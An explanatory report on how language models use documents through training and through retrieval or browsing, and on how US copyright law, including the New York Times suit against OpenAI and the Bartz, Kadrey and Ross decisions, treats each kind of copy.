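# Training-time and retrieval-time use of content: copyright, site preferences, personal data and safety filtering

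## How a model takes in a document: training, retrieval and browsing

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It can use a document in two ways. In training use, a developer uses the document to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. In retrieval use, a system puts the document into the model's context, the text available to the model while it produces an answer. This doesn't change the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers a request.

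A chatbot trained on a newspaper article and a chatbot that looks the article up may give a user much the same answer, but they handle the article quite differently. Lawmakers, website owners and AI developers wrote many of their rules with training in mind. Those rules cover copyright, the signals websites use to turn away automated visitors, personal data, and the removal of dangerous material from training data. Whether they apply to a system that searches the web depends partly on which copies of a document are made, who causes them to be made and how long they last.

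Much of the public detail about how models take in documents comes from litigation. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), its partner Microsoft and a group of news publishers each asked a federal court in New York to rule on central questions in their copyright dispute before any trial. Each side describes the process to its own advantage, so the points they agree on are more reliable than either account alone.

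### The training route

Developers can collect training documents with a crawler, a program that gathers web pages in bulk without a particular user asking for them. To collect "Snow Fall: The Avalanche at Tunnel Creek", a 2012 New York Times feature, a crawler requests the page from the newspaper's server and saves the response. Developers can also use pages that someone else has crawled. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the news publishers' cases, OpenAI says it used a filtered version of an index of billions of pages from the non-profit Common Crawl, and built further datasets from other websites. Some articles are obtained without a crawl. The marketing news site PPC Land reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* that OpenAI obtained a research corpus of more than 1.8 million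 Times articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium.

The saved page consists mostly of code, so scripts extract the natural-language text and leave the rest. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) names two extraction tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, that OpenAI used for an early dataset called WebText. According to the complaint, neither tool can keep copyright notices and footers, and Dragnet keeps the author and title only if they are inside the main text. The newspaper calls the removal intentional. OpenAI calls it a side effect of looking for usable prose and concedes that some of this information may be lost, so by either account "Snow Fall" can enter the dataset without its byline.

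According to the publisher Ziff Davis, whose account the court summarised in its *Opinion and Order* (2025), OpenAI then copies the compiled datasets into its own storage systems before training on them. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the parallel case brought by the book authors, describes the remaining steps, in which software removes duplicates, converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and splits it into excerpts.

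Then the weights change. The model receives an excerpt, say "drink red wine with", and assigns a probability to each possible next word; in OpenAI's illustration "chicken" gets 35% and "beef" 20%. The training software compares this forecast with the word that really follows. The usual measure of the gap, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word: if the text continues with "beef", the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.6, whereas a forecast of 90% would have cost only 0.1. For every weight *w* the software works out how the loss *L* would respond to a small change, and moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

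*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η is a small step size. The cycle repeats millions of times over different excerpts, and a large model has up to trillions of weights. Any one article nudges a great many of them very slightly, and other articles nudge the same ones.

OpenAI keeps some of the collected text out of this cycle as a test set, to measure how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. An article in the test set has been crawled, extracted and stored without affecting the weights, so it falls outside training use in the strict sense, although its copies exist only for the sake of training.

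OpenAI and The New York Times disagree about whether the model's weights contain a copy of the Times article "Snow Fall". OpenAI says that the model stores no particular excerpt. The Times prints a ChatGPT answer that contains the article's opening paragraphs, and argues that the model memorised them. According to OpenAI, its expert used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered 2.3% of their content on average, while the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI, but they still support the modest conclusion that the weights can serve as a partial copy of a small share of works, and that nobody has extracted the text of most works.

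### The retrieval route

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not look anything up, so it had no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ended. In early 2023 OpenAI added a web-browsing function, Browse, which has also been called Browse with Bing and ChatGPT Search.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks when MoMA, the New York museum, opens today. ChatGPT converted the question into a search query with added context, "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The query went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, as PPC Land reports from the same filing. Bing returned links and short snippets, and ChatGPT selected the pages that might be relevant and then requested them. Browse picked out a limited excerpt from each page that came back. The excerpts informed the answer but did not appear on the user's screen. The model combined facts from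 several pages into a reply with links, under a limit on how many words could come from any one source. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or grounding.

If a user asks how many people were on the slope at Tunnel Creek, a search may return a snippet of "Snow Fall", ChatGPT may open the article, and the sentence mentioning 16 skiers and snowboarders may enter the model's context. By OpenAI's count, though, more than 96% of the copies that the publishers attribute to Browse were only snippets from Bing, and OpenAI never requested the full pages.

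The snippets depend on copies that Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, had already made when it collected the pages and built the index that Bing searches. So a retrieval system also depends on bulk copying, often by another company and well before anyone asks a question.

The New York Times describes the steps of grounding in nearly the same order: the product receives a prompt, copies articles related to it, and gives the model both together. The two sides disagree about the output, which OpenAI describes as facts in the model's own words, while the complaint includes outputs that reproduce several paragraphs at a stretch. One example is a long passage that Microsoft's Bing Chat reproduced from an October 2023 article about the Hamas attack on Israel. Training data for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, ended in April 2023, so the passage must have come by retrieval. Comparing an article's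 date with the training cutoff is one of the few ways an outsider can tell retrieval from training, but it doesn't help with older articles, such as one from 2012, which could have come by either route.

### The copies each route makes

A single article can exist in nine forms along the two routes. The durations are based on how such systems generally work, and a company's retention policy may shorten or lengthen them.

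| Route | Copy | Who triggers it | How long it lasts | Can its holder delete it? | Is the source traceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Raw page in a crawl archive | The crawler's operator | As long as the operator keeps the archive | Yes, though others may have downloaded it | Yes, by page address |
| Training | Extracted text in a dataset | The developer | As long as the developer keeps the dataset, often across several models | Yes, with no effect on models already trained | Only if the developer kept the address; title and byline may be gone |
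| Training | Tokenised excerpts | The developer's software | The training run, or longer if the developer reuses them | Yes | Only through the dataset's records |
| Training | Traces in the weights | The developer's software | The life of the model | Not as a separate item | Not from the weights alone |
| Retrieval | Page in a search index | The search engine's crawler | Until the next crawl or a removal | Yes | Yes |
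| Retrieval | Search snippet | A user's question | The request, plus any log | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval | Fetched page | A user's question and the model's choice | The request, unless the system caches it | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval | Excerpt in the context | The retrieval system | The answer or the conversation, plus any log | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval | Answer, with any quotation | A user's question | As long as the user or provider keeps the conversation | Yes, unless a court forbids it | Yes for linked pages |

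Everything in the table except the weights is a record that somebody can find and erase. The article's effect on the weights has no location of its own, which makes personal data much harder to correct or erase after training.

On the retrieval side, how long the answer and its log are kept is the least predictable. For part of the publishers' dispute with OpenAI, the company had to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that continuing duty, with exceptions. In a July motion for sanctions, the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations, making them unsearchable. The dispute shows that how long a conversation is kept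 can depend on the provider's data management and on court orders as much as on the user who started it.

Readers can't always trace an answer to its sources, because a page can shape the answer without being cited. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, the company's search tool can return every address the model consulted, and that list is often longer than the list of citations in the answer.

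### What an agent adds

In the simplest kind of search, the system submits the user's query once and answers from the top results. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, runs the search itself. OpenAI makes this distinction in its documentation, where a reasoning model "actively manages the search process". As of November 2026, its tool lets such a model search, open a page or look for a phrase within a page, and refine later searches based on what it has read. A run can last several minutes, and developers can lift the standard cap on how much text the searches return.

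Each request therefore produces more copies, and the link between the user and each copy gets weaker. The person who asked about museum hours more or less asked for the museum's page, but someone who requests a report on the economics of a drug names no page, so the agent decides which sites to visit.

Long tasks also involve more text than the context window can hold. OpenAI limits the window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that can hold more. Developers commonly work around such limits by having the agent write notes to a file, drop the original pages from its context and reread the notes when it needs them. The notes are another copy of the content, usually paraphrased, and they identify the source only if the agent recorded it.

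Agents can also submit forms and place orders on sites, and change records in other people's software. In its overview of its crawlers, OpenAI lists ChatGPT-User, a program that visits pages when a user asks a question, and notes that users may also interact with outside applications through ChatGPT. Unlike reading a page, placing an order or submitting a form changes the other party's system, and deleting the agent's context afterwards doesn't undo the change.

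### Hard cases at the boundary

Whether a document changed any of a model's weights is a clear test that quickly classifies most cases. The test works less well when a system uses the same text twice or keeps retrieved text for a long time.

**Training on conversation logs.** Suppose a ChatGPT conversation from last week includes an excerpt of "Snow Fall" that Browse fetched. So far, the article has been used only for retrieval. If the developer later fine-tunes a model on the log (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), the excerpt is also used for training. Developers often compute the loss only on the model's answer, but this does little to keep the article out, because the excerpt is part of the input from which the model predicts that answer and so influences the update. To exclude the article, the developer would have to drop such conversations or remove both the excerpt and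 whatever the answer took from it. Otherwise, text from a site that blocks training crawlers but allows retrieval could still end up in the weights.

Search engines train models to predict which pages suit a query. This is training use because it changes the models' weights, even though the product is an ordinary list of links. This overlap complicated the work of a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that was drafting machine-readable statements of what AI systems may do with a page. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* recounts how the group arrived in October 2025 with separate categories for training and for use by a trained system. Participants objected that permission to appear in search would be useless without permission to train for search, and a search provider's representatives confirmed that traditional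 search has a strong need for such training. A small design team then proposed categories defined by output, each of which included whatever training that output required. The proposal was not a finished standard, but the objection behind it is sound, because a ban on all weight changes would also prohibit training for much of what site owners think of as plain search.

**Stored embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a passage. A separate model with fixed weights computes one for each passage in a collection and one for the user's question, and the system looks for passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖) for a question *q* and a document passage *d*, which equals 1 when the directions match exactly. The database stores the passage or its address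 with the embedding so that the system can give the text to the language model. This is retrieval use, and the operator can delete a single entry. But as with a training dataset, somebody assembles the collection in bulk before any question is asked and may keep it for years. According to the law firm CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*, the EU's intellectual property office found it uncertain whether copyright or database rights govern such retrieval. If the operator also fine-tunes the embedding model on the collection, that step is training use.

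**An agent's long-term memory.** An agent can save notes in a text file in one session and reload them in another. The notes reach the model through its context, so they count as retrieval however long they last. Their effect can be close to that of training, since a sentence saved in January may influence answers in June to questions unrelated to the original request. The practical difference is that someone can open the file and delete the sentence. If the developer trains a later model on the notes, they become training data, as conversation logs do when used the same way.

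**A page cached for later users.** AWS's *Web Search* documentation describes a service that by default answers both searches and page requests from a snapshot of web content inside Amazon's own systems, without visiting the live site. OpenAI's *Web search* guide lists a mode for agents that also searches only saved content. These too are retrieval uses because no weights change, but the copy need not have been made in response to a user's question. A page fetched for one user might also be saved and served to others. LLMrefs' *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, a vendor's blog post, proposes testing this by having the tool open a page live, waiting a few minutes, and requesting the page again with live access switched off. Getting the page back would suggest that the fetch had fed a shared store, though one company's test is weak evidence of how OpenAI's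 system works in general.

A single crawl can also collect pages for both training and retrieval. OpenAI runs one crawler for search and another for training, and says that if a site allows both, it may use a single crawl for both purposes. The site's server log would then show one visit, and the site's owner couldn't tell from it whether the page went into a search index, a training set or both.

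## US copyright law on training

Under US copyright law, copies from a single crawl could be lawful in a search index but unlawful in a training set. Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Fair use, which judges developed and Congress later wrote into the Copyright Act, excuses some copying without permission. Courts apply it separately to each use of a work.

US courts have not settled whether fair use covers the training of large language models. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the question as open on 5 November 2026, and no ruling seems to have closed it by early December. Two trial judges in California accepted training as fair use in June 2025, though one condemned how the developer had obtained some of its books and the other thought that developers would generally have to pay. On 29 September 2026, the first appeals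 court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, the maker of a legal search tool.

### Four factors, applied to each use

The Act lists four factors for judging fair use. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief in the litigation against OpenAI, explains them before taking a side. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. It helps the copier if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose and doesn't merely take the original's place. The second is the nature of the copied work, since factual writing gets less protection than fiction. The third is how much of the work the copier took, and the fourth is the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. Courts weigh all four together, but purpose and market effect usually matter most.

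The Supreme Court stated the rule about separate uses in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), writing that "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another". Warhol had made a series of portraits from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and his foundation later licensed one of them to a magazine. The Court judged only that licence. It found that the portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the portraits.

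Courts can likewise judge the parts of a single product separately. When authors sued Google for scanning whole libraries, the federal appeals court in New York looked separately at the search function, the short snippets shown to users and the digital copies libraries could download. In 2015 it approved all three, for different reasons. A court could therefore allow copying "Snow Fall" for training but not copying it to answer a question, or the reverse.

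### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books and downloaded millions more from pirate sites. It kept them all in a central library from which it chose training material. Judge William Alsup considered these uses separately. He found training "transformative—spectacularly so" and thought it reasonable to copy entire books for that purpose. He wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they drew on a book they had once read. He also accepted the scanning of purchased books, but he refused to excuse the pirated library, which Anthropic meant to keep whether or not it trained on a given title.

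Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had already won on training, so its liability came from how it had obtained and stored books.

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Meta, too, had taken books from pirate sites, to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Both judges assessed each use separately, but they disagreed about where one use ended and the next began. Chhabria saw the downloads as a step towards training, so the pirated source didn't defeat Meta's fair use defense by itself.

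Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered almost nothing on market dilution, the argument he considered most promising. If a developer trains a model on romance novels, for example, users can produce new romances quickly and cheaply. The new books need not copy a sentence or plot from the training set, but together they compete for the same readers, so human authors sell less and have less reason to write. Courts usually look for a particular copy that replaces a particular original. Chhabria thought similarity mattered less here because the model learned from the authors' own expression and could flood their market. He acknowledged that such indirect harm had never made a difference in a case before.

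Alsup had rejected a similar complaint by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing authors. Chhabria answered that teaching children doesn't give one person the means to generate countless books very quickly. The judges disagree mainly about whether that difference in scale should matter in copyright law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that each judge ruled on the record before him, and neither decision binds another court.

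### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. The headnotes appear above the opinion and link to the relevant passages. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions. The system was not generative, so it wrote no text of its own.

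Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described how Ross trained its software in an opinion for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court (Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*). Ross hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

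An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, although the underlying opinions were worded noticeably differently. The trial judge compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed that those headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

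*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary published a week later, goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to anyone. The court accepted that this made a slight difference, but called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law and Ross used them to build a tool for the same job.

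Ross relied on the Google Books decision and on older cases that let software makers copy code to make their programs work with other people's. The court found both different from Ross's case. Google's search tool could send readers to the books, but Ross meant to replace Westlaw. The software makers had to copy code to reach elements that nobody owned. Ross could have written its questions from free opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying".

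The largely factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross copied only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes (about 0.008%), but the amount copied did not favour it, because the court regarded each headnote as a complete work and saw no need for Ross to copy any. Market effect favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute.

Ross's retrieval was lawful, and nobody disputed that it could show its users public court opinions. However, it had trained the part of its system that chose the passages on material it had no right to use. Lawful output is therefore no defence to a claim about training, at least where the finished product competes with the source. This affects anyone who trains a model to rank search results, even if their system doesn't generate text.

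Whether the public can see a copy may matter little to fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a law firm's note on the June hearing, reports that in April the court found that the website UpCodes was probably making fair use of copyrighted building standards when it published them word for word. The standards had become part of building codes, UpCodes' purpose was to tell people what the law is, and its opponent had failed to prove that the site took the opponent's market. UpCodes fared better than Ross, even though UpCodes displayed whole texts to the public and Ross kept its copies in a training set.

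Critics object to both the protection of the headnotes and the fair use ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, contends that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. Headnotes plausibly qualify because Westlaw tells its editors to state the law accurately and generally to follow the court's language. But the 2,243 headnotes at issue all differed in wording from the court opinions, which suggests that the editors had some choice. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag had criticised the trial court's earlier fair use ruling. He found it puzzling to call the use untransformative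 when the outputs didn't replicate the headnotes.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomes the same reasoning, and Madigan (2026) writes for the group in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it applies beyond search tools. The facts of the case limit how widely it can apply. Jahner (2026) noted before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that Ross used legal summaries of low creativity and competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. A general chatbot also has many purposes that a newspaper or a novel doesn't share. The decision is a greater threat to a developer that trains a specialised product on a rival's material, and courts outside the Third Circuit need not follow it.

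### The government's defence of training

The Department of Justice filed its Statement of Interest in New York on 1 September 2026, four weeks before the Ross decision. The department divides the making and use of a language model into three stages, acquiring data, training and output, and says each may raise distinct questions of copyright law. It defends only training, so the statement doesn't help a developer accused of piracy. The department also accepts that an output which reconstructs a protected work may not be transformative. The statement doesn't bind the judge, and the department openly argues from an interest in American dominance in AI.

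On market effect, the department argues that training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace anything the public might buy. It says outputs should be analyzed separately and cause no relevant harm unless they closely resemble protected expression, because nobody owns a genre. The department accuses Chhabria of treating training and output as one use, and of adopting the dilution theory without proper argument from the parties. It says that, by his logic, Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway damages whenever she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked.

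The comparison has the same weakness as Judge Alsup's analogy to schoolchildren, because Didion could not write and sell a whole genre of new stories in a week. The department replies, in effect, that if technology requires new copyright principles, Congress should write them.

Its argument is also unbalanced, because it credits training with all the benefits of the finished models, from translation to scientific discoveries, but excludes the competition those models create. If training is judged separately from the models' use, neither the benefits nor the competition should count. The Third Circuit instead judged Ross's training by the product it served. It counted Ross's competition as harm although the product displayed none of Westlaw's protected text, which is hard to reconcile with the department's test. Ross had drawn the court's attention to the government's position, and Thomson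 Reuters replied that the position did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

In a brief supporting the plaintiffs against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences exist and that courts should count damage to them. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees. Any fair use deprives the owner of a fee they might have charged, so counting that fee would assume that the use required a licence. The Alliance's argument becomes somewhat stronger as more developers pay for licences, but a voluntary payment doesn't prove that the law required one. The department adds that compulsory payment would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford it.

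In the New York case, OpenAI also disputes that the publishers have suffered any loss. Its expert economist compared individual users' browsing before and after they started using ChatGPT and found no effect on visits to the larger publishers' sites. The New York Times has a record number of subscribers, and two-thirds of the Times works in the case date from before 1981. The user-level comparison is more informative than the subscriber numbers, because a growing newspaper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticised the study but produced no empirical analysis of their own showing a fall in traffic.

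### How much text a trained model gives back

The defence of training depends heavily on the public not receiving the copied works. Judge Alsup noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that Anthropic's models gave anyone copies or close imitations of their books. The publishers suing OpenAI allege that its models do reproduce their work in this way, and both sides have tested whether they do.

OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and the longest matches it reports are 29 and 43 words long. At the highest of these rates, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 matches. In a separate test, the expert questioned OpenAI's models on 710 randomly chosen works and found no verbatim reproduction in more than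 68,000 outputs.

These studies measure what ordinary users are likely to see, which depends partly on OpenAI's safeguards, including training its models to refuse requests for old articles. The forced-prompting experiments are a better guide to what the weights contain. In their version of these experiments, the publishers' experts used unreleased OpenAI models and settings unavailable in the consumer product. They extracted text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average got less than 4.4% of the text of those works. If the works were of similar length, that is at most about 0.1% of all the text.

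OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the Google Books case, where the authors lost even though their experts had pieced together 16% of a book from snippets. The comparison is useful but somewhat favours OpenAI, because Google's snippets were scattered fragments, while a continuous passage from the start of a news article can give a reader most of the article's content. The figures also don't settle whether memorised text makes the weights themselves a copy, which some foreign courts have already ruled on.

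Even if OpenAI won completely on training, that would not decide the publishers' claims about Browse, which concern different copies. It might, however, defeat their complaint that OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing such information with reason to know that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. OpenAI argues that if training is fair use, there is no infringement to conceal, and Chhabria accepted that argument for Meta in June 2025. OpenAI also cites a 2026 case in which the New York appeals court ruled in favour of the image company Shutterstock, which had removed data from every uploaded picture mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information.

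## US copyright law on retrieved pages and AI answers

The copies ChatGPT makes when it looks up a news article serve a different purpose from the copies in a training set, so they need their own fair use defence. As of early December 2026, no US court seems to have decided whether fair use covers a chatbot that fetches news and uses it to answer questions. The suit furthest along is the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders and had not yet ruled on the two sides' September motions.

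The publishers argue that retrieval copies their articles and that the answers meet the same need as the articles, so readers stop visiting their sites. They also argue that AI companies could have bought licences. OpenAI and Microsoft dispute each of these claims.

### What the parties ask Judge Stein to decide

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) applies the four fair use factors separately to pretraining and Browse. OpenAI acknowledges that Browse "implicates copying that is separate from the pretraining process". It asks Judge Stein to rule that this copying is fair use or, failing that, that sites which had not yet blocked Browse had given an implied licence.

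According to PPC Land, the publishers divide the same conduct more finely, seeking judgment on copying at five stages: acquisition, training, grounding, outputs and a fifth that was redacted in the September version of their brief. They filed a fuller version on 16 October. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), a summary from a site that follows these cases for authors, lists "trading" articles among the alleged infringements, which may be the redacted stage. The publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of Bing's search index between 2019 and 2022 and later secretly ran a crawler for OpenAI.

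Browse did not exist until 2023, so OpenAI can't have acquired that copy of the index for Browse. If the allegation is true, Microsoft collected pages for a search engine and then passed them to a model developer for another purpose. Microsoft could have had the right to hold the pages for search without having the right to pass them on.

For now, the publishers are pressing their claims about grounding and outputs only against Microsoft. They say the same claims against OpenAI won't be ready to decide until Stein rules on their motion for sanctions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that 17 media organisations accuse OpenAI in that motion of withholding evidence and acting in bad faith. If a federal court finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence on purpose, it can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Such an order could mean that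 the publishers don't have to prove some of what ChatGPT told its users.

OpenAI asks Stein to rule in its favour on Browse, but the publishers haven't yet asked him to rule against it, so the likely outcomes are a win for OpenAI or a trial. Microsoft, however, could win or lose outright on grounding. It says in its own motion that the publishers had every chance to opt out of grounding and have no evidence that its products replace their work, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

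### Copies that readers never see

OpenAI's main response to the copying claim is that Browse copies very little, because over 96% of the alleged copies were only Bing snippets. This figure considerably narrows the dispute with OpenAI, but the total number of alleged copies is undisclosed. If the publishers allege a million, up to 40,000 could still involve more than a snippet. The figure also does little to help Microsoft's case, because its crawler had to copy the whole page before Bing could extract a snippet.

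OpenAI argues that copying a work internally to reach material that copyright doesn't protect is a recognised fair use, and it applies this argument to the excerpts that Browse takes from full pages without showing them to users. It cites a 2003 decision by the federal appeals court in Chicago about a company that wanted local tax assessors' property data. The data was inside a copyrighted database program, and the court said the company could copy protected material if that was the only way to extract the facts. OpenAI also relies on a 1992 decision that let a games maker copy Sega's code to learn how to make its cartridges run on Sega's console.

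The Third Circuit refused to extend the software cases to Ross because Ross did not need to copy Westlaw's headnotes. Browse has a stronger argument that it needs to copy, since no system can find out what an article reports without reading it. That need is weakest for an event that fifty outlets covered, since the system could do without any one of them, and strongest for an exclusive investigation, where the publisher has spent the most on reporting. Copyright protects an investigation's wording but not the money and effort behind it, so general copyright law would produce this awkward result even without AI.

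OpenAI relies most on the Google Books precedent. Google had copied millions of entire books, but the appeals court in New York focused mainly on how much text the copying made available to the public. OpenAI applies the same measure to Browse, citing its limit on words from any one source. The publishers reply that the companies copied whole articles. Under Google Books, copying whole articles matters less than what the answers contain, at least if the internal copies are secure and serve a legitimate purpose.

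A defendant might also argue that a page held briefly in memory is not a copy. US law counts a copy only if it lasts for more than a transitory period, and in 2008 the same New York court found that 1.2 seconds in a cable company's buffer was too short. Few retrieval systems could rely on this rule, because they usually hold a fetched page for longer than 1.2 seconds while they write the answer, and may keep it in a log or cache afterwards.

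### Answers in place of articles

The publishers say that an article and an answer grounded in it have the same purpose, to tell people the news. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that, to support this, they quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning links to look through.

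OpenAI calls Browse an interactive research tool that finds pages, extracts facts and writes something new. OpenAI's brief opens with facts that the publishers report but can't copyright, such as Gustavo Dudamel's appointment as music director of the New York Philharmonic and the battery life of the new iPhone. It also reproduces a September 2024 exchange in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. A newspaper can't stop anyone from repeating the forecast time, and a reader who wanted only that time didn't need the newspaper's prose.

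The Google Books court considered almost the same situation, imagining a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds 1921 in a snippet and no longer buys or borrows the book. The author may lose a sale, but copyright doesn't protect that sale, because the student wanted a fact. OpenAI argues that this reasoning defeats any complaint that chatbots satisfy a demand for information.

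The Google Books decision gives AI developers considerable support, but Google had designed its snippets so that they would seldom be enough for a reader. Each was about an eighth of a page. A search showed at most three from a book, and Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might give readers all they wanted. The court relied on these limits when it found that the snippets did not compete with the books. A chatbot's developer wants the answer to be enough, so the decision supports extracting facts from a page more clearly than it supports answers that replace a visit to the page.

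In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that recorded television broadcasts around the clock, let clients search the transcripts and played them clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News challenged the clips but not the search function. The court held that the clips were not fair use because they gave clients nearly everything they might want from Fox's programmes without payment to Fox. Helping clients find material was a new purpose, but the clips served the same purpose as the original broadcasts. An AI answer made up of a few facts is closer to Google's snippets, while one that retells a whole feature article is closer to TVEyes's clips.

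OpenAI also points out that Browse links to its sources. On the related question of whether ChatGPT conceals where text comes from, OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged reproductions of articles and concluded that users would have recognised the source in 63. Crediting sources makes the product look more like a search engine and less like a rival publication. But fair use has no separate factor for credit, and a link helps a publisher's market only if people click on it.

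Publishers and AI companies also dispute whether the copying is justified. After the Supreme Court's decision on Warhol's portrait of Prince, someone who uses a work for much the same purpose as its owner needs a good reason for copying that work in particular. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary of the publishers' brief of 23 October, reports their argument that the companies had no such reason, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise. This is a strong argument against training on news, since a model can learn English from other sources. It hardly applies to retrieval, because a model can't report yesterday's council vote without a source that covered it. Retrieval therefore has the better justification for copying, although training more clearly serves a different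 purpose from the original work.

### Lost readers and lost fees

The publishers argue that they don't have to prove any loss, because fair use is a defence and whoever claims it must show that they did no harm. The appeals court in New York does place this burden on the copier. That weakens OpenAI's complaint that the publishers' experts produced no traffic study of their own, although a judge may still hesitate to find harm that nobody has measured.

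The publishers do have evidence from Microsoft, whose internal records show lower click-through rates for the publishers' sites in its chatbot, Copilot, than in ordinary Bing search, though the public version of the brief omits the figures. This evidence is directly relevant to retrieval because it compares two ways of presenting material from the same index. The comparison could still be misleading if people ask Copilot different kinds of questions than they ask Bing.

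OpenAI's own traffic study found no effect, but it measures the adoption of ChatGPT as a whole and can't separate answers based on web pages from those based on the model's training. The age of many of the articles also helps OpenAI less with retrieval, because people use Browse largely for current information, and newspapers mostly sell current news.

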